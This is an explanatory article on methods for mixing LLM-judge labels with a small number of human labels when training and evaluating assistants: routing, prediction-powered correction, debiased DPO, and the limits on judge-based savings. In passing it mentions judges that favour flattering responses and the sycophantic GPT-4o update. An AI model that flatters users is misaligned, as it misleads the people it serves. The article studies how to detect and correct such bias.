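| What people do | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
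|---|---|---|
| Write principles | Preferences the judge couldn't guess, such as a taste for poems about the sun | A judge that misapplies the principles |
| Label selected pairs | Mistakes on hard or unfamiliar cases | Mistakes the judge makes confidently and consistently |
| Check the judge on a random sample | Systematic errors, such as a lean toward flattery | Errors on rare topics |
| Judge the finished assistant | Habits that build up during training, such as heavy use of jargon | Which labels caused the habit |

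Principles take the least human work, because one sentence applies to every pair. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence down to matching the style, and told it to give more weight to those at the top. People can use a list like this to set weights like those in the case of Tom and Nadia's lease. But the instructions didn't specify exact trade-offs, such as how much clarity would make up for a small inaccuracy. Those were left to GPT-4o, and someone has to look at its verdicts to find out how it made them.

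### Which pairs should people label?

Sending selected pairs to people is known as routing. It works only if the developer can guess where the judge went wrong without already having the right answers. Xu and colleagues used a reward model to make this guess:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. For each pair, the researchers take the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred and subtract its score for the other one. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's labels. A gap near or below zero means that it doesn't.
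3. They flip the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, since these are very likely to be mistakes. People label the next-worst pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on GPT-4o's labels minus the doubtful ones. The process then returns to step 2.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the rest. In total, the method used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dialogue pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the Reddit summary pairs (about 6,500). On dialogue, agreement with held-out human labels rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model. On summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

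They then trained assistants with DPO and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred them to the starting model:

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting the pairs clearly beat choosing them at random. Its lead over all-human labels is less certain, at about two standard errors on each task.

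Real savings would probably be smaller, because the experiment used labels from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. The researchers had first flipped the labels that looked wrong, so few careless mistakes remained. People labeling only the hardest pairs would probably make more mistakes than usual.

The method also can't catch errors the judge makes consistently, because a reward model trained on the judge's labels can only flag verdicts that don't fit the judge's other verdicts. If the judge nearly always picks the more flattering response, the few pairs where it correctly rejected flattery will look like mistakes, and step 3 might flip them.

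Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by first asking the user to check a few of the reward model's most confident labels. The check covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 dialogue pairs. If the user often disagrees, the principles need rewriting. The check would quickly expose a judge that had no information about its developer's preference for poems about the sun, but it could miss a moderate bias.

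*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a method that starts with human-labeled pairs that the current reward model gets wrong, then searches a large pool for similar pairs. Judge models label these new pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. This can uncover a consistent bias toward flattery if the human-labeled set contains pairs that reveal it.

In a test of one round, the researchers added new pairs to a reward model's training data and measured its average score on several benchmarks. The score rose by 2.3 points when people had filtered the new pairs, and by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when judge models alone had filtered them. The score was 0.9 points higher when the judges were given similar human-labeled examples than when they were not.

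How the people worked also mattered. In a separate comparison, labelers who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. With notes on what the user wanted and guidelines for the particular pair, they improved it by 1.1. With a full procedure that included search engines and running code, they improved it by 3.2. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy fewer, more careful labels. (The full procedure also let people consult chatbots, as long as they made the final decision, so the most valuable "human" labels weren't purely human.)

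### Ignorance and disagreement

A judge can be uncertain about a pair because it lacks information about what people think or because people disagree. Human labels can resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by treating a judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. Suppose a judge predicts that 80% of people would choose Response A in the case of the airline miles, and that its record makes this prediction worth five labels. If we then ask five people and two choose A, the new estimate is

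(5 × 0.8 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 60%

After 100 people, the judge's guess would hardly matter. If the estimate settled near 60%, further labels would only confirm that people are split.

Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how people had split on each pair, and each prediction was about as informative as five human labels. Lail then compared ways to choose a tenth of the pairs for further human labeling. Choosing the pairs where the judge's prediction of the split seemed most uncertain removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the most total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the more complex method.

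The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It averaged above 90 out of 100, although the judge's errors were three times as large as sampling noise would explain. In another test, where the judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice, it reported about 91% confidence when given no information about a die and close to 0% when told only that the die was weighted, but its errors were about the same size in both cases.

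Disagreement among several judge models may also indicate where human judgments are needed, but judges often share mistakes. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about which crop of a photograph looks better, used agreement among five judge models to decide how many people would assess each of 106,995 pairs. People gave all the final labels without seeing the models' votes. This protects against errors shared by all five judges, but it requires at least one human label for every pair.

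A cheaper approach is to accept a judge's verdict only when its estimated confidence is high enough to meet a target rate of agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) does this with a learned estimate of confidence and a target of 85%. Its method met the target more consistently than methods using simpler estimates. But agreement could average 85% overall and still be much lower on a rare subject.

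### Why did splitting the budget fail?

Routing seems to conflict with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that splitting a budget between human and synthetic data rarely beat using the better source alone. The way the money was divided can't be the main reason for this conflict. At $1.30 per human label and one cent per model label, Xu and colleagues' dialogue data would cost about $12,600 for human labels and $1,600 for model labels. That split, roughly 89 to 11, is not far from the 95-to-5 split that Banerjee and colleagues tried.

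Xu and colleagues used human labels to correct GPT-4o's mistakes on pairs it had labeled. Banerjee and colleagues instead added human-labeled pairs whose prompts and responses differed from those in the synthetic pairs, so the human labels never corrected synthetic labels.

Even well-chosen human labels can have little effect when mixed with the model's labels. In a version of the routing experiment that started with GPT-4o mini's labels, Xu and colleagues trained the reward model without repeating the human labels or removing the doubtful model labels. After five rounds, its accuracy on dialogue had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps included, it reached 87.7%.

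Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could improve their synthetic results. The routing experiments suggest it could, but nobody has tried it on their data.

### Correcting the judge's average

People can also correct a large set of verdicts by labeling a small random sample. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new assistant to the old one. A judge compares 50,000 pairs of responses and picks the new assistant 62% of the time. On another 500 pairs from the same source, the judge picks it 60% of the time and people pick it 53% of the time. The judge therefore overrates the new assistant by about 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 62% − 7%, or 55%. In general:

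estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

This is called prediction-powered inference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace the idea to survey statistics from the 1970s.

It may seem odd not to use the human figure of 53%, since people are the standard. But a sample of 500 can be unlucky. The judge liked the new assistant slightly less on the sample than on the large set (60% against 62%), which suggests that the sample happened to be a bit unfavorable. The human average is then probably a bit low too. How much to adjust it depends on how closely the judge tracks people, so a better version includes a weight w:

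estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

With w = 1 this gives 55% again, and with w = 0.5 it gives 54%. If judge labels are unlimited and w has its best value, the variance of the estimate is

human-only variance × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and judge labels. The same factor applies to the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

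The formula is easiest to use when people prefer each assistant about half the time and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. Then r is twice the agreement rate minus 1, and the best w equals r. The last column of the table shows how many human labels are needed for the estimate to fall within 2 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

| Agreement with people | r | Human labels saved | Human labels needed |
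|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | about 2,400 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | about 1,800 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | about 1,540 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | about 860 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | about 460 |

A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time saves only a quarter of the human labels. With w fixed at 1, it would save none, and a judge with 70% agreement would make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone.

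A related method corrects the judge's average by measuring how often the judge correctly identifies good and bad answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the correction needs many more human labels to reliably reduce bias when the judge is weak. By its formula, a judge that is right 60% of the time needs about eleven times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

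This only works if the human-labeled pairs are a random sample. The judge was probably wrong on an unusually large share of the pairs a developer selected for routing, so treating that share as typical would overcorrect the average. A developer who wants to both fix the training data and measure the judge therefore usually needs a separate set of human labels for each.

The correction also moves the estimate toward the judgments of whoever labeled the sample. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. By the formula above, using the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by roughly 18–37% with experts and by less than 1% with crowdworkers.

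The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't simply careless. They seem to have valued something else, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. An agreement rate therefore means little without a description of the raters, and a developer who wants to serve several groups needs a sample from each.

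### When the judge is no better than the model

The savings are also limited when the assistant is at least as good as its judge, which is common with new models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many verdicts it gives. The limit applies when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the assistant succeeds, because the square of r is then at most 0.5. The proof covers every unbiased way of combining a random sample of true labels with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts.

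For example, suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of those answers. In the best case, the judge flags every wrong answer, which is 10% of the total, and its only mistakes are false alarms, which make up another 10%. Half of the answers it flags are therefore correct. This gives an r² of 0.44, so 1,000 human labels are worth as much as 1,800 would be without the judge.

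Another judge could also be right 90% of the time by approving every answer, but its r would be 0, so it would save no human labels. The table's 64% saving at 90% agreement doesn't apply to either judge, because the numbers of right and wrong answers are far from equal. Developers should therefore report the correlation as well as the agreement rate.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the largest possible gains on real tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the judges' yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the correct labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, the gain sometimes approached a factor of two but never reached it. This fits the simpler formula, which gives a factor of 1.96 for GPT-4's agreement rate with the experts of about 85%.

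If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum gain doubles to a factor of four. This is plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with some mathematics problems, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also increased the gain on MMLU, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model.

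The limit applies to any cheap substitute for the labels a developer wants, so it is not a reason to prefer crowdworkers. If crowdworkers judge medical answers less accurately than the assistant writes them, adding their labels can at most double the value of the physicians' labels.

### From a corrected average to training labels

Correcting an average doesn't correct any individual label. In the example with the two assistants, the developer learns that the judge overrates the new one by about 7 points, but not which of the judge's 50,000 verdicts are wrong. A model trained on those verdicts would still learn the judge's mistakes.

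A training loss is also an average, so Xia and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to it. They calculate the DPO loss on the pairs the judge labeled. On a smaller set of human-labeled pairs, they calculate it twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and they subtract that difference during training.

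This correction can work where simply adding human labels fails. Suppose two responses differ only in jargon, and a judge picks the one with jargon in 54% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge again picks jargon 54% of the time, but people pick it 46% of the time. Adding the 500 human labels to the judge's 10,000 lowers the overall share to 53.6%, so training would still favor jargon. The correction instead subtracts the 8-point gap between the judge and people from the judge's 54%. This gives 46%, so training would favor plain language.

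The correction can remove only patterns that show up clearly in the human sample. If 1% of pairs are about grief, a sample of 500 contains about five of them, far too few to estimate how the judge errs on that subject. The method also becomes less precise if the human-labeled responses came from a different model. Researchers then have to reweight each pair by how likely the two models were to write its responses, and with long responses a few pairs can dominate the result.

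Xia and colleagues found that the correction improved results in experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and nearly matched training on all the available clean labels. Models supplied some of the "human" labels in these experiments. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that generate images. The correction helped most when the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences, and it remained competitive with fully human-labeled training with far fewer human labels.

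### Judging the finished assistant

Training can turn a slight bias into a strong habit however good the labels are, so people also need to judge the trained assistant. About 385 human comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points, even without a judge model. Separate estimates for each of ten groups would take about 3,850 comparisons, which would cost around $4,000 at $1 each or $40,000 at $10 each. That is still far less than a large set of human training labels would cost.

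A model judge could reduce the number of human judgments needed for each group, but only if its verdicts track that group's preferences. An overall agreement rate doesn't establish this, and the evidence on personas suggests that judges often get differences between groups wrong.

The answer also depends on what the developer asks people. OpenAI's user tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured only immediate reactions, and adding more users wouldn't have fixed that. To learn whether an assistant's advice serves people well, a developer has to ask some of them again a few weeks after they receive it. These later judgments are slow to collect, and no judge model can supply them in advance.

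Lambert sees a similar division of labor in evaluation more generally. Judge models can score outputs cheaply, but people still have to create the tests and establish the right answers. For the hardest material, finding anyone who can label it may matter more than the number of labels. For a new medical question, a developer might need only a few hundred labels, but each could take a specialist an hour.
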